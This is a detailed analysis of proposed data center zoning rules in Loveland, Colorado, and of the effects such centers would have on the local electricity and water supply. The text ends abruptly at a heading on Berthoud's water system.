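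Staff referred to "industrial zones," but the code has only one zone in that category. They may want to include the Employment Center zone, as the code does for heavy logistics. That zone is also meant for offices, hotels, child care and housing, so including it would put large data centers closer to the people the new rules are supposed to protect. Leaving it out would give developers fewer sites and make the industrial zone's boundaries much more important.

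### Three hypothetical projects

A 2 MW data center would draw about as much power as 2,100 Colorado homes, by FAS's household comparison. If the data center had no industrial-scale cooling, its developer could apply today despite the suspension. Under the proposal, staff would still approve it without a hearing.

That is the lightest of the code's four kinds of approval. For a "limited" use, staff also check the project against standards specific to that use, such as a minimum distance from homes. An "adaptable" use adds public notice, a neighborhood meeting and a written comment period, but staff still make the decision. The council could move small data centers into either category, which would give neighbors some protection without requiring a hearing for every small project.

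The suspension blocks an 8 MW data center if it uses industrial cooling, even though it is under the power threshold. Under the proposal, it would need the meeting, the hearing and the council vote, like a much larger project. It is less clear whether it would also have to be in an industrial zone. The NoCo Herald describes tighter zoning for both industrially cooled and larger projects, but the limit to industrial zones applies to large-load centers, and Platte River defines a large load as one above 10 MW.

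The same 8 MW building could get staff approval if the city decided that its cooling was not industrial, so the new code needs a test for industrial cooling. Cooling capacity is the obvious test, but it could make the 10 MW threshold almost irrelevant. An 8 MW building needs roughly 2,300 tons of cooling, and a 1,000-ton limit would cover nearly every data center above about 3.5 MW. A test based on water use or noise at the property line would better address neighbors' concerns.

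A 25 MW colocation center would be larger than Broomfield's biggest data center, Chase's 20 MW facility, according to Denver7's *Broomfield City Council considers temporary ban on new data center development*. It would use as much power as about 26,000 homes, or more than four-fifths of the homes in Loveland. The suspension currently blocks such a center. Under the proposal, it would need a site in a permitted industrial zone and would have to go through all three steps of review. A developer with land outside those zones would first have to persuade the council to rezone it.

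Calling the project a colocation center might not change how the rules treat it, because the main threshold is based on power use. Staff also want to distinguish data centers by type as well as size, but type is difficult to regulate because a colocation company can lease its whole building to one technology company, and tenants can change after the city approves the project. If the rules were easier on colocation centers, the city would have to decide how many tenants a center needed to qualify and what would happen if all but one left.

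### Exactly 10 megawatts, and growth after approval

The suspension applies to data centers using "at least" 10 MW, but the proposed review process might not cover a project of exactly 10 MW. The NoCo Herald describes the new process as applying above 10 MW, with by-right approval continuing below 10 MW. A project at exactly 10 MW would fall into neither group, unless its cooling equipment put it in the stricter one.

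The gap may come from the Herald's AI-generated summary of the presentation, or from staff borrowing Platte River's definition of a large load. Loveland could easily fix it. Larimer County's draft rules put projects from 10 MW to just under 30 MW in one tier, according to The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026), so a 10 MW project clearly belongs there. Loveland should decide how to treat a 10 MW project before adopting the rules, because developers like round numbers and are quite likely to propose one.

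A data center that grows after approval is a harder problem. An operator could open at 8 MW, then replace its servers with denser AI equipment and reach 12 MW without enlarging the building. The current code's definition of development excludes many interior changes that don't add floor area, but it includes expansions of an existing use and "material changes to the operational characteristics" of that use. This should cover a 50% increase in power, though an operator might still argue that new servers are ordinary maintenance. The new rules could prevent that dispute by requiring a permit whenever the site's total power reaches 10 MW.

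The definition of development also includes any new use of a building. A conversion like the one Spark considered at the former Woodward plant, which made industrial equipment, would therefore count even if the structure stayed the same. That makes it harder to argue that such a conversion would need only building permits.

### Noise, distance and heat

Zoning can help with some of the concerns staff raised on October 12 about noise, heat and closeness to homes, schools and habitat, but a list of permitted zones won't solve them all.

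Loveland's code allows public schools by right even in the industrial zone, so confining data centers to that zone wouldn't guarantee any distance between the two. A minimum distance requirement would keep new data centers away from existing schools. The council would also have to decide whether a data center could expand after a school opened next to it.

Data center noise depends more on the equipment and the distance to the nearest home than on the zone. Cooling fans run day and night, so a limit designed for occasional factory noise may not be strict enough at night. Backup generators are much louder but run only for tests and outages. The rules could set one limit for constant noise and restrict generator tests to certain hours.

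The code already defines an environmentally sensitive area, but staff should be careful about reusing the definition. It covers floodplains, stream corridors and significant wildlife habitat, but also former landfills, land once used for hazardous industry, and a catch-all for similar places. A rule keeping data centers away from all these areas could therefore exclude old industrial land, which may be among the better places to build them. A buffer around habitat and streams would do more good.

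The worry about heat has a physical basis. On a 10-acre site, a 25 MW data center running at full power would release about 600 watts of heat per square meter, roughly three times the sunlight the same land receives on average over a year. Air would carry much of this heat away, so the figure doesn't show how much warmer a nearby street would get. The code could require developers to model that for each project and provide the results before the neighborhood meeting.

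### Taxes, grants and enforcement

Economic Development Director Marcie Willard was scheduled to tell the council on October 27 how the economic effects vary with a data center's size, and City Attorney Vince Junglas was to cover the legal context and enforcement options, according to The NoCo Herald. The outlet's report on the session doesn't include Junglas's advice or any estimate of jobs or revenue, but it lists ways the city could share in the proceeds or protect itself. Several of these, including take-or-pay contracts and a separate rate for large loads, concern utility customers. An excise tax and voluntary grants are the two that would work outside the utility bill.

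An excise tax applies to a particular product or activity, in this case probably something like electricity use or computing capacity. No proposed rate has been reported. A 25 MW data center running at full power all year would use 219,000 MWh, so a tax of $1 per MWh, for example, would raise $219,000.

Colorado's Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, a 1992 constitutional amendment, requires voters to approve a new local tax and limits when a city can ask them. Loveland can next ask on November 2, 2027. The suspension will have expired by then unless the council extends it. If staff meet their schedule, the council will have adopted zoning rules months before the vote. A tax on operations could probably still apply to a data center approved before the vote, since the filing-date rule protects an applicant only from changes in land-use law. But council members should not approve a project on the assumption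 that voters will pass the tax.

One councilor also suggested fees, which do not need a public vote if they cover the cost of a service. Loveland already charges a capital expansion fee on new buildings, based on square footage for commercial and industrial development. Floor area is a poor measure for data centers because a building full of AI servers can use many times the power of a warehouse of the same size.

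Voluntary grants are payments that a developer offers to the community. They could begin sooner than a tax because they need no election. When a city negotiates a payment with an individual developer and makes it a permit condition, Colorado law generally requires the payment to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A grant for a library would be hard to justify that way, so the city could accept it but not demand it. Even a voluntary offer could look bad if it arrived while the council was deciding on the permit. Publishing every offer before the hearing and keeping grants out of the approval criteria would help.

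A megawatt limit should be easier to enforce in Loveland than in most cities because Loveland owns the electric meters. Staff could check an operator's peak demand against its permit every month. The city's meters wouldn't record power from on-site generators or fuel cells, so the permit would also have to require the operator to report their output. The permit should also give the city an option between a small fine and closing the building, such as a cap on new servers until the operator applies for a larger limit.

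### A ban, a permit or a public vote

The disagreement at the October session was partly about whether the council should ever consider a hyperscale project. The staff outline would let a developer apply for one and let the council decide. The councilor who favored a ban would remove that option.

A city that already knows it doesn't want hyperscale data centers would do better to ban them in its code than to rely on case-by-case permits. A council has broad discretion when it adopts a general rule such as a ban, but when it decides on a single application, it has to apply the criteria in its code to the evidence from the hearing. If a 200 MW project met every standard for noise, distance and utilities, a council that refused it only for being too big could have trouble defending that decision in court.

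The case for permits is that a ban rejects projects before anyone has seen them. A large data center might reuse its heat and bring its own power supply, and a permit process would let the council consider that. But the council could change a ban later for an attractive project, and under a ban it would face less pressure from a developer who had already spent millions on an application. On balance, a ban on the largest projects seems the safer choice for a city of Loveland's size. It would have little downside if the council set the limit well above the colocation projects that some members want to consider.

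The effect of a hyperscale ban would depend mostly on the megawatt threshold it sets. A ban starting at 100 MW would still allow a 90 MW data center, which would use almost three times as much power as all the homes in Loveland. If the threshold were 10 MW, the ban would also cover the 25 MW colocation center that one councilor asked about. That councilor opposed hyperscale centers too, so the council members may disagree less than it seems. A limit between 25 and 100 MW might satisfy both the member who wanted a hyperscale ban and the one who wanted to learn more before rejecting colocation.

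The Coalition for Sensible Data Center Regulation in Loveland wants permits and public votes for data centers of any size. If its speaker meant a council vote in a public meeting, the staff proposal already provides one for larger projects, and the dispute is about the small ones. A small project could be a server building no louder than a supermarket, and sending every such building to the council would take a lot of time for little benefit. The adaptable category would give neighbors notice and a meeting instead.

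A citywide election on each project would be legally harder. Colorado allows initiatives and referendums only on legislative decisions, and a permit for one project is generally an administrative decision. It would be legally safer for residents to vote on the rules, for example through an initiative that set a maximum size. They could then settle the question once instead of voting on every application.

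### The timetable into 2027

The council's next study session, on December 8, will cover power and water. The Planning Commission is due to hold a study session in January, when staff will share what they have learned and ask for commissioners' views before drafting the code. Staff hope to bring provisions to the council for adoption in late spring or early summer.

One commissioner had asked for study sessions before staff developed any proposals, so that the commission could weigh alternatives. That won't quite happen, because by January the council will have been discussing the outline for more than two months. The commission can still influence the details, and it may have views on giving up its final say over conditional uses. Another commissioner said the commission would discuss taking public comment at its study sessions, given how strongly people felt.

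Five months is enough time to write and adopt an ordinance, but only if the council gives staff clear instructions early. The council has not yet chosen between banning projects over a certain size and letting them apply, and each option needs different code text. The utilities session is meant to inform that choice, and staff have promised to discuss the proposals further afterward. The council can't vote on December 8, so it may have to give its directions informally or schedule a separate vote in early 2027.

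A delay until late summer would leave little spare time before the suspension expires. The Planning Commission would need to hold a hearing on the draft, and if the council then changed the size limit or the list of zones, staff might have to send it back for a second hearing. If the suspension expired before the rules were adopted, developers could again file under the 2018 code.

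## Electricity for a large data center

A data center in Loveland would need electricity as well as permission under the zoning rules. Platte River Power Authority generates or buys the city's electricity and carries it over high-voltage lines to local substations. Loveland's own utility delivers it from there to homes and businesses and bills them.

Loveland is one of four communities that own Platte River Power Authority, and each must buy essentially all its electricity from the utility under a contract that runs through 2075, according to the utility's *Platte River orientation* (2026). Platte River would therefore be mostly responsible for finding enough power for a data center in Loveland, and customers in the other owner communities, Fort Collins, Longmont and Estes Park, could share the cost of a mistake. Loveland customers face the same risk from data centers in those communities,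 so Loveland has an interest in Longmont's power cap.

Platte River's board sets the wholesale rates, and federal and state utility regulators generally don't review them. Loveland has two of the board's eight seats, held by Mayor Patrick McFall and utilities director Sharon Israel. The city can negotiate its own contract with a data center, but it needs votes from other communities to set the wholesale price.

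### What 10 or 100 megawatts would add

Loveland's utility sold 727,650 MWh to its 42,691 customers in 2025, according to Platte River Power Authority's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Platte River delivered 3,174,542 MWh to all four communities that year. Their combined demand peaked at 678 MW, below the record of 707 MW set on July 28, 2021. The table compares these energy totals with the electricity data centers would use if they ran at full power all year.

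| Data center | Annual use | Share of Loveland's 2025 sales | Share of Platte River's 2025 deliveries to its owners | Share of the 2021 record peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 87,600 MWh | 12% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 25 MW | 219,000 MWh | 30% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 100 MW | 876,000 MWh | 120% | 28% | 14% |

A 100 MW data center would use more electricity than all of Loveland's current customers combined. Even a 10 MW one would increase the city's electricity sales by about an eighth.

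The energy shares are about twice the peak shares because a data center runs day and night, while homes and shops use much less power at some hours than at others. The four communities averaged about 362 MW in 2025, a little over half their peak. Loveland averaged about 83 MW. If its demand follows the same pattern as the whole system's, it peaks at around 155 MW, and a 100 MW data center would raise that by almost two-thirds.

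### Why sudden growth is hard to serve

Electricity demand usually grows slowly enough for a utility to plan years ahead. But a large data center can need its full capacity almost at once and at a single site, which may require a new substation or transmission line, as Platte River Power Authority's *Large loads* explains. Platte River wasn't planning for much growth. In May it forecast that sales to its owners would fall by 0.7% in 2027, according to its *Board of Directors presentations* (2026).

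Adding power supply takes much longer than adding servers. Platte River signed a contract in early 2025 for a battery in Weld County and expected it to start operating in December 2026. The battery can deliver 100 MW, enough to run a 100 MW data center, for four hours. In August, Platte River was still negotiating to buy power from a 200 MW wind project that should start in 2029, according to Platte River Power Authority's *Board of Directors packet* (2026). If the project performs like Platte River's existing wind farms, it will produce about 750,000 MWh a year, less than a 100 MW data center would use.

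Platte River also has to replace its coal plants, all of which it plans to retire by the end of 2029. They had 431 MW of capacity at the end of 2025 and supplied 41% of the system's energy that year. A state law passed in 2026 lets a municipally owned utility keep a coal unit open through 2032 if it notifies the state this year. A large data center would strengthen the case for keeping a unit open, because Platte River would otherwise have to replace the coal power and supply the data center at the same time.

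Over a whole year, energy isn't especially scarce. In 2025, Platte River generated or bought about 1.3 million MWh more than its owners took. It joined the Southwest Power Pool's regional market in April 2026, and day-ahead power there averaged only $21.68 per MWh that month. But much of that surplus came from coal plants, and power can be scarce on hot summer evenings even if it is cheap in April. The Southwest Power Pool issued several levels of energy emergency alerts during hot weather that July.

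A data center that runs around the clock would need power in those hours too. One that could cut its use for a few hours on the worst days would be far easier to serve, even if it used almost as much electricity over the year.

### Platte River's large-load policy

The board adopted a policy for these customers on December 11, 2025. Platte River's website puts the threshold at more than 10 MW, but the 2026 tariffs in Platte River Power Authority's *Board of Directors meeting packet* (2025) also cover requests for exactly 10 MW. They close the ordinary wholesale rate to any retail customer requesting 10,000 kilowatts or more of new "service entrance capacity," which is the size of the customer's connection.

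Loveland could use the same measure in its zoning code and would then not have to choose between average and peak use. The city would still have to count on-site generation separately.

Customers above the limit come under the Large Customer Service Tariff. Loveland and Platte River can also apply it to a customer with a metered demand of only 1 MW, so the 2 MW data center that staff could approve without a hearing might still need an individually negotiated power contract. The large-load policy takes its definition from this tariff and could arguably cover such a project too, but the 10 MW figure on the website suggests that Platte River doesn't intend this.

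Platte River Power Authority's policy *New Large Load* (2025) has staff begin by checking a company's finances and operating history. Staff should also find out how committed the company is, how it would use power and whether it would bring its own generation or storage. The company must pay for the staff and consultant time this takes, which should discourage developers who ask many utilities about the same project.

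Engineers then study what the grid would need, while staff track whether the developer has a site, zoning and permits. A developer could ask for a study even during Loveland's suspension.

If the project goes ahead, Platte River and the city set checkpoints and requirements for infrastructure investment and financial security. The policy's principle is that large customers "pay their own way." A data center can supply some of its own power, but Platte River has to find the rest, and the rates are supposed to recover the full cost.

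The data center would sign its service agreement with Loveland. Platte River would be a third-party beneficiary, so it could enforce the agreement in court without signing it. The agreement must cover the length of the contract, who pays for infrastructure, and whether and when the utility can interrupt service. Platte River's board approves the wholesale charges, which Platte River normally adjusts at least once a year as its costs change.

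The policy is sound, but it doesn't set a minimum contract length, a minimum payment or the size of a deposit, the numbers that would matter most in a negotiation. Platte River and the city utilities were still working on a rate study in January, according to the agenda in Platte River Power Authority's *Utility directors’ meeting* (2026). No customer was using the large-customer tariff in May, so nobody has yet tested it on a data center. Loveland's council can ask utility officials about the missing numbers when they appear before it on December 8.

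State law might not fill these gaps. Senate Bill 102, a 2026 bill that failed, was meant to protect other customers from data center costs. Platte River worked to exempt municipal utilities from the bill and secured amendments it considered favorable. If the 2027 bill has a similar exemption, Loveland's customers will depend on Platte River's policy and the city's contract for that protection.

### How other customers could end up paying

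The simplest way is for the utilities to build something for a data center that then closes. If they borrowed $50 million for a substation, power lines and generating capacity, at 4.5% over 20 years, they would pay about $3.8 million a year. Platte River paid about that rate on bonds it sold in June. If the data center closed after five years, the utilities would still owe about $41 million.

Who paid the rest would depend on whether Loveland or Platte River had borrowed the money. If Loveland had, its customers would pay an average of about $90 a year each. If Platte River had, the roughly 179,000 customers in the four communities would pay an average of about $21 a year each. Businesses would pay more than the average and most homes less.

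A customer that stays can also shift costs to other customers if it uses much less power than it said it would. The utility still has to pay for the capacity it reserved, but it has fewer megawatt-hours of sales to recover the money from.

Existing customers may have to help pay for a data center's power even when it does everything it promised. This would happen if Platte River had to buy expensive power to serve the data center and averaged that cost into everyone's rate. For example, Platte River's ordinary rate in 2026 includes $25.83 per MWh for fuel and other variable costs. If power for a 10 MW data center cost $60 per MWh instead, the difference would be about $3 million a year.

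Smaller data centers on the ordinary rate also pose some of this risk. Platte River bills each community for at least 75% of its average peak demand over the previous three years, even if its current demand is lower. If an 8 MW data center closed after three years, Loveland's minimum bill could still include 6 MW of that demand. This would cost the city up to about $80,000 in a month when the minimum applied, most likely in spring or fall. The amount would shrink as the data center's peaks dropped out of the average.

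A rising bill is not by itself evidence of a data center's costs. In May, Platte River projected that Loveland's average wholesale price would rise by 8.4% in 2027, to $88.36 per MWh, mainly because of the move away from coal. It has also projected a cumulative increase of 59.5% for the four communities between 2026 and 2036. Residents would have reason to resent any further increase, but the council will need separate accounts for the data center to know whether it caused one.

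### Contracts, deposits and rates

Loveland is considering several protections for its other utility customers, according to The NoCo Herald. One is a take-or-pay contract, under which a data center pays for its reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

Suppose a data center reserves 10 MW and agrees to pay for at least 80% of it, but uses only 3 MW. The utility would bill it for 8 MW of capacity. At Platte River's ordinary 2026 charges for generation and transmission capacity, that comes to about $1.36 million a year, compared with $510,000 for 3 MW. The actual charges would differ because a data center of this size would have its own rate.

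Take-or-pay works only while the contract lasts. Colorado Springs requires a 10-year contract and collateral from customers using more than 10 MW, according to CPR News' *Colorado Springs Utilities 2026 plan adds requirements for large load power users* (2025). In the example with $50 million of borrowing, about $30 million would still be owed after ten years. Loveland would need a longer contract or faster payments to avoid leaving that debt to other customers.

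The city could also make the developer pay for infrastructure up front, as Colorado Springs does. If the developer pays for a substation before construction starts, the city has no loan to repay when the data center closes. This is the strongest protection for local equipment, but it is harder to apply to generation because Platte River might serve a data center from a mix of power plants and market purchases, with no single new plant for the developer to fund.

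Loveland could require security, such as a cash deposit or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't), for costs that the developer doesn't pay in advance. Developers often put each data center in a separate company with few other assets, so a contract with that company alone may be worth little if it goes bankrupt. A guarantee from a financially strong parent company would help, but cash or a letter of credit is safer. Spark was still looking for partners when it contacted Loveland, and a project at that stage would need strong security.

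The amount of security should match what other customers could lose. In the $50 million example, the city could require security for the full loan at first and reduce it to $41 million after five years. Requiring $50 million throughout would tie up the developer's money unnecessarily, while a deposit covering a few months' bills would be far too small.

For a data center that stays open, a utility can create a separate rate class and charge the data center its own costs instead of averaging them with everyone else's. Colorado Springs Utilities assigns any market purchases for a large customer only to that customer. Loveland could do the same with the $60 power in the earlier example, so other customers wouldn't pay the extra $3 million.

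A separate rate is the better choice for a data center above 10 MW, because a customer that big justifies the accounting. A surcharge on the ordinary rate would be simpler, but the city would have to update it as costs changed. If the city set the surcharge at $20 per MWh and the extra power cost $34, other customers would pay the difference.

These protections work best together, because an up-front payment doesn't cover the price of power and a separate rate doesn't help after the customer has left. The council can't settle the details in the zoning code alone, but it could make a signed power agreement a condition of opening a large data center.

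### When a large customer can lower bills

The main argument for accepting a data center is that it can spread a utility's fixed costs over more sales. About two-thirds of what Platte River expects to charge its owners in 2027 covers costs that change little with each additional megawatt-hour, such as power plants, transmission lines and debt.

A constant 10 MW load would cost about $5.6 million a year at Platte River's ordinary 2026 charges, excluding a smaller monthly charge based on each community's past sales. That is about $64 per MWh, compared with Loveland's average of $81.52. The price is lower because a data center that runs all day makes fuller use of the capacity it pays for.

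About $2.3 million of that would cover variable costs, and the remaining $3.3 million would go toward fixed costs. If Platte River already had enough power plants and lines, the $3.3 million could reduce what its other customers pay. That is about 1.3% of Platte River's expected 2026 revenue from its owners.

Higher costs could erase that $3.3 million benefit. If power for the data center cost $60 per MWh, the extra expense would use up $3 million of it. If the utilities also had to spend $50 million on equipment and capacity, other customers would be about $3.5 million a year worse off at the ordinary rate.

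Platte River's history supports both sides of the argument. Its rates rose by 73% between 1978 and 1984, when it was building its main coal plant. Over the next 19 years they rose by only 0.1% a year on average, partly because Platte River sold power from its excess capacity. More buyers for an existing plant's power help everyone who is paying for the plant, but building another plant for a new buyer is much riskier.

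Platte River now has spare energy in many hours but is about to lose its coal plants, so the case for a data center is strongest if it can cut its use when power is scarce. The large-customer tariff allows for such interruptions. The data center could shift some computing to another site or draw on batteries. Switching to diesel generators would also relieve the grid, but would produce the noise and exhaust that worry neighbors.

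A 10 MW data center that accepted interruptions and paid for its own equipment could plausibly lower other customers' bills a little. A 100 MW data center would add 14% to the record peak and almost certainly require new supply, so Loveland should assume it will raise costs unless the contract clearly prevents this.

### Berthoud's power suppliers

In Berthoud, a data center's location would determine its supplier, because Xcel Energy and Poudre Valley Rural Electric Association (PVREA) have separate service territories in and around the town.

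PVREA serves 56,930 meters in Larimer, Weld and Boulder counties. In PVREA's *Planning for Growth*, chief executive Jeff Wadsworth describes the cooperative's approach as "growth pays for growth." A large new customer has to pay the full cost of the infrastructure needed to serve it, so that existing members don't have to. The principle is good, but infrastructure is only part of the cost. Wadsworth doesn't explain how the cooperative would deal with expensive wholesale power or a data center that closed early.

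He points out that Colorado law requires the cooperative, PVREA, to serve all electric load in its territory. It can make a data center pay for its connection, but it can't refuse to serve one because the town doesn't want it.

PVREA has long been a member of Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, a cooperative that sells wholesale power to local utilities in four states. In 2025, Tri-State proposed a special tariff for loads of 45 MW or more, according to *Will Data Centers Show Up in Colorado's Rural Areas?* (Best, 2025). Federal regulators rejected it, saying they lacked jurisdiction, which left Tri-State to file with regulators in Colorado and the other states. It is unclear whether Colorado has since approved a version. Even if it has, a 45 MW threshold would exclude a 25 MW data center, so PVREA would need its own contract terms for one.

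Tri-State had received requests for 4,000 MW of data center power, more than its total generating capacity of 2,500 MW. Its chief executive told Best that many of the companies were "just shopping." A utility that built for all of them could leave its members with a large bill, which is a good reason to charge for studies and demand deposits early.

The Colorado Public Utilities Commission regulates Xcel's rates. Colorado utilities were beginning to use special tariffs to protect other customers from the cost of serving large loads, according to KUNC's *More data centers are coming to Colorado* (2025). It is unclear what contract length or financial security Xcel would require from a data center in Berthoud.

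Xcel has well over a million electric customers in Colorado, so the cost of one failed project would be small for each of them. But it also serves the Denver area, where most of the state's large data centers are. The QTS campus in Aurora alone has a demand of 177 MW. Berthoud residents who buy their power from Xcel could help pay for a data center in Aurora even if the moratorium keeps data centers out of their own town. Those customers have to rely on the state commission, while PVREA's members can vote for the cooperative's board.

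## Water for cooling in Loveland and Berthoud

The amount of water a data center uses depends largely on how it gets rid of heat. Two data centers that each draw 10 MW can differ in water use by tens of thousands of gallons a day.

### How cooling systems use water

Evaporative cooling usually relies on a cooling tower, where some of the warm water from the building evaporates and carries heat into the air. Each gallon that evaporates absorbs about 2.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat. A 1 MW data center gives off 24,000 kWh of heat a day, so it would have to evaporate about 9,300 gallons a day to remove all its heat this way. The tower also needs water to replace what the operator drains to limit mineral buildup.

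Dry cooling passes heat to the outside air through coils and fans, much like a car radiator. It uses almost no water but more electricity, especially on hot days when compressors have to run. Some systems run dry for most of the year and spray water only in hot weather. Liquid cooling combined with such a system can be efficient in both water and power, according to *Data Center Impacts on the Environment, Public Health, and Energy Costs*, a memo by Colorado's legislative staff (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026).

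A closed loop circulates the same liquid past the servers in sealed pipes, but something still has to cool that liquid, and it could be a cooling tower. In *Water and Datacenters*, a presentation by the environmental group Western Resource Advocates, Bean (2026) warned New Mexico legislators that closed-loop systems don't necessarily use little water. If a developer promises Loveland a closed loop, the city should ask what will cool it on a July afternoon. The city should ask the same about Deep Green's oil baths, because the swimming pools that use their heat need little of it in July.

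Developers have a financial reason to choose evaporative cooling. If dry cooling raised a 10 MW data center's power use by 10%, the extra electricity would cost about $560,000 a year at Platte River's ordinary wholesale charges. Evaporative cooling might use 34 million gallons of water a year, which would cost about $235,000 at the average residential rate in the City of Loveland's *2024 Fact Sheet*. Water would have to cost more than twice as much before dry cooling became cheaper to run.

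Loveland's 10 MW threshold adds to that incentive, because the extra power for dry cooling could push a 9.5 MW project over the limit. The suspension also applies to projects with industrial-scale cooling, but this removes the advantage of evaporative cooling only if the term covers cooling towers.

### Withdrawal, consumption and capacity

A data center's water consumption is the part of its withdrawal, or total intake, that doesn't return to the river, mostly because it evaporates. A cooling tower that withdraws 100,000 gallons might evaporate 75,000 and send 25,000 to the sewer, where the city can treat it and return it to the river. Most of the water from showers and sinks goes back to the river, so a cooling tower leaves less for downstream users than homes that withdraw the same amount for indoor use.

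Treatment capacity and water rights each limit Loveland's water supply. Treatment capacity is how much water a plant can clean in a day. Water rights determine how much raw water the city may take from rivers and reservoirs, often over a season or a year. Loveland's plant can therefore have spare capacity in a year when the city is short of raw water.

### A rate from Colorado Springs

Colorado Springs Utilities' *Protecting existing customers, serving large data centers* gives an average demand of 2.6 MW per center for seven local data centers larger than 1 MW, "with an average water use of 24,000 gallons of water per day." If each center uses 24,000 gallons, the rate is about 9,200 gallons per MW per day. If that figure is the total for all seven, which have a combined demand of 18.2 MW, the rate is about 1,300 gallons per MW per day.

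The figure of 24,000 gallons a day fits better as the total for all seven data centers, although the wording suggests that each center uses that much. The utility also says data centers use less than 0.05% of its system's 60 million gallons a day. A total of 24,000 gallons would be 0.04%, while 24,000 gallons for each center would add up to 168,000 gallons, or 0.28%.

The percentage supports the lower rate but doesn't prove it, because someone who mistakenly divided one center's use by the system total would also get 0.04%. The higher rate is also close to the 9,300 gallons needed to remove all of a data center's heat by evaporation. A yearly average that high seems unlikely in Colorado Springs, where cold outside air can provide much of the cooling in winter. The lower rate is probably right, and the higher one is a useful upper estimate for a data center that relies heavily on evaporation.

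The national average falls between the two. U.S. data centers consumed about 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023, according to Vilonen and colleagues. The centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity that year, or roughly 176 billion kWh, so they averaged about 0.38 liters (a tenth of a gallon) of water per kWh, or 2,400 gallons per MW per day. The memo converts the 66 billion liters to more than 500,000 acre-feet, but the correct total is about 53,500. An acre-foot is 325,851 gallons, enough to cover an acre one foot deep.

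The national average predates much of the recent AI construction. Evaporative cooling is especially common in newer, larger data centers, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), so 2,400 gallons could be too low for a new hyperscale site. But Colorado Springs Utilities expects that some new, efficient centers could use less than 1,000 gallons a day in total.

### What this would mean for Loveland

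Loveland's water treatment plant could treat 38 million gallons a day in 2024. It treated an average of 18.84 million gallons a day from May to September and 6.62 million from December to February. The table compares those figures with the water use of a 100 MW data center.

| Rate | 10 MW, gallons a day | 100 MW, gallons a day | 100 MW as share of plant capacity | Share of summer average | Share of winter average |
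|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Springs, if 24,000 gallons is the total | 13,000 | 132,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| National average, 2023 | 24,000 | 238,000 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Colorado Springs, if 24,000 gallons is per center | 92,000 | 923,000 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 14% |

Even at the highest rate, a 10 MW data center in Loveland would use only as much water as about 490 households, based on the city's average of 190 gallons per household per day. It would use as much electricity as about 11,600 households, based on the city's average of 20.7 kWh per household per day, so its power supply deserves more concern than its water use.

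At the highest rate of water use, a 100 MW data center would use about 337 million gallons a year, or 7.6% of the water Loveland treated in 2024. At the lower Colorado Springs rate, the share would be about 1%.

These are annual averages, and evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather. On the hottest days, a 100 MW data center might evaporate 930,000 gallons and drain another 300,000, about 1.2 million in total. Lawns need the most water at about the same time of year. Loveland used 26.11 million gallons on its busiest day in 2024, so even with the data center, the plant would have had more than 10 million gallons of capacity left. But the pipes near the site might not be large enough, and the developer should pay for any upgrade.

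The sewer plant has less spare capacity. It can handle 10 million gallons a day and received 9.4 million on its peak day in 2024. The 300,000 gallons drained from cooling towers would take half of what remains if the two peaks coincided. They probably wouldn't, since sewer flows tend to peak in wet weather, but the city should check before accepting a project of that size.

### Loveland's supply in the 2026 drought

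Loveland gets water from the Big Thompson River and from the Colorado River basin on the other side of the Continental Divide. The Colorado River basin water comes through the Colorado-Big Thompson (C-BT) and Windy Gap projects. Loveland Water and Power's *Water Shortage Response Plan* (2026) notes that relying on two basins helps in a drought because conditions can differ between them.

An older, undated supply list from the City of Loveland shows 12,178 C-BT units. Each unit yields up to one acre-foot a year. The share of an acre-foot depends on a quota that the board of Northern Water, which allocates the water, sets each spring. The quota often rises in dry years because C-BT water is meant to supplement other supplies.

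Colorado had its warmest water year and lowest snowpack on record in 2026, according to Lenz (2026). Northern Water (2026) reported that its staff considered a 100% quota justified, but the board chose 80% to save water for later years. At that quota, Loveland could receive about 9,700 acre-feet if it still holds 12,178 units, about 2,400 fewer than at a full quota. A 100 MW data center would use about 1,030 acre-feet a year at the highest rate and 150 at the lowest.

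The board's decision therefore affected Loveland's supply more than even a data center with very high water use would. But the data center would use water every year, including years when the quota and the river were both low.

The C-BT project delivered more than 211,000 acre-feet in 2026, about 103% of normal, according to The NoCo Herald's *C-BT Project delivered more than 211,000 acre-feet in 2026 drought* (2026). That helped cities get through the drought, but Lake Granby, the project's largest reservoir, was below its seasonal average going into 2027. The board is due to set the next quota on April 8, shortly before Loveland's staff hope to bring data center rules to the council. A second dry winter would be a much better test of Loveland's supply than 2026 was, because the region has already used some of the water it stored in earlier years.

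The drought's effects varied widely. Nearby Greeley kept its normal lawn-watering rules after declaring an adequate water year in April, according to the City of Greeley's *Greeley Water and Sewer Board Declares Adequate Water Year, Urges Wise Stewardship* (2026). But the Greeley Loveland Irrigation Company ended deliveries on August 28, and Evans had to irrigate some neighborhoods with drinking water, according to the City of Evans' *Some City Neighborhoods to Transition to Potable Water for Irrigation* (2026). Elsewhere in Colorado, some towns were running out of drinking water, Thakor reported for NPR in *After a historic drought, here's one way Colorado is keeping its taps* (2026).

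It is unclear which drought stage Loveland had in force. Its plan has four mandatory stages. The first, for a projected shortage of 1% to 10%, limits residents to watering lawns three days a week, and the second limits them to two. For industrial processes, staff work with each business to find savings that don't disrupt essential operations. A data center could therefore negotiate its water savings during a shortage in which homeowners face fixed limits.

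Restricting lawn watering first in a shortage is practical because outdoor irrigation accounts for more than half of Loveland's summer demand. It uses over 9 million gallons a day, about ten times the highest average for a 100 MW data center. Data center operators also can't let servers overheat. But a data center with both dry and evaporative cooling equipment could use less water during a shortage, and the city could require this in its service agreement.

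Farmers might be affected before homeowners. The plan's early measures include suspending rentals of raw water to agricultural users. If a data center used some of the city's surplus, Loveland would have less to rent to farms, even in years with no lawn restrictions.

Loveland expects 9,450 acre-feet of space in Chimney Hollow Reservoir, which should make its Windy Gap supply more dependable. The plan estimates that the reservoir will be fully online by 2027, but at a February meeting a staff member called the date to begin filling it "a moving target," according to Loveland Water and Power's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The city shouldn't promise the reservoir's water to a data center until the reservoir holds water.

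### Berthoud's smaller system

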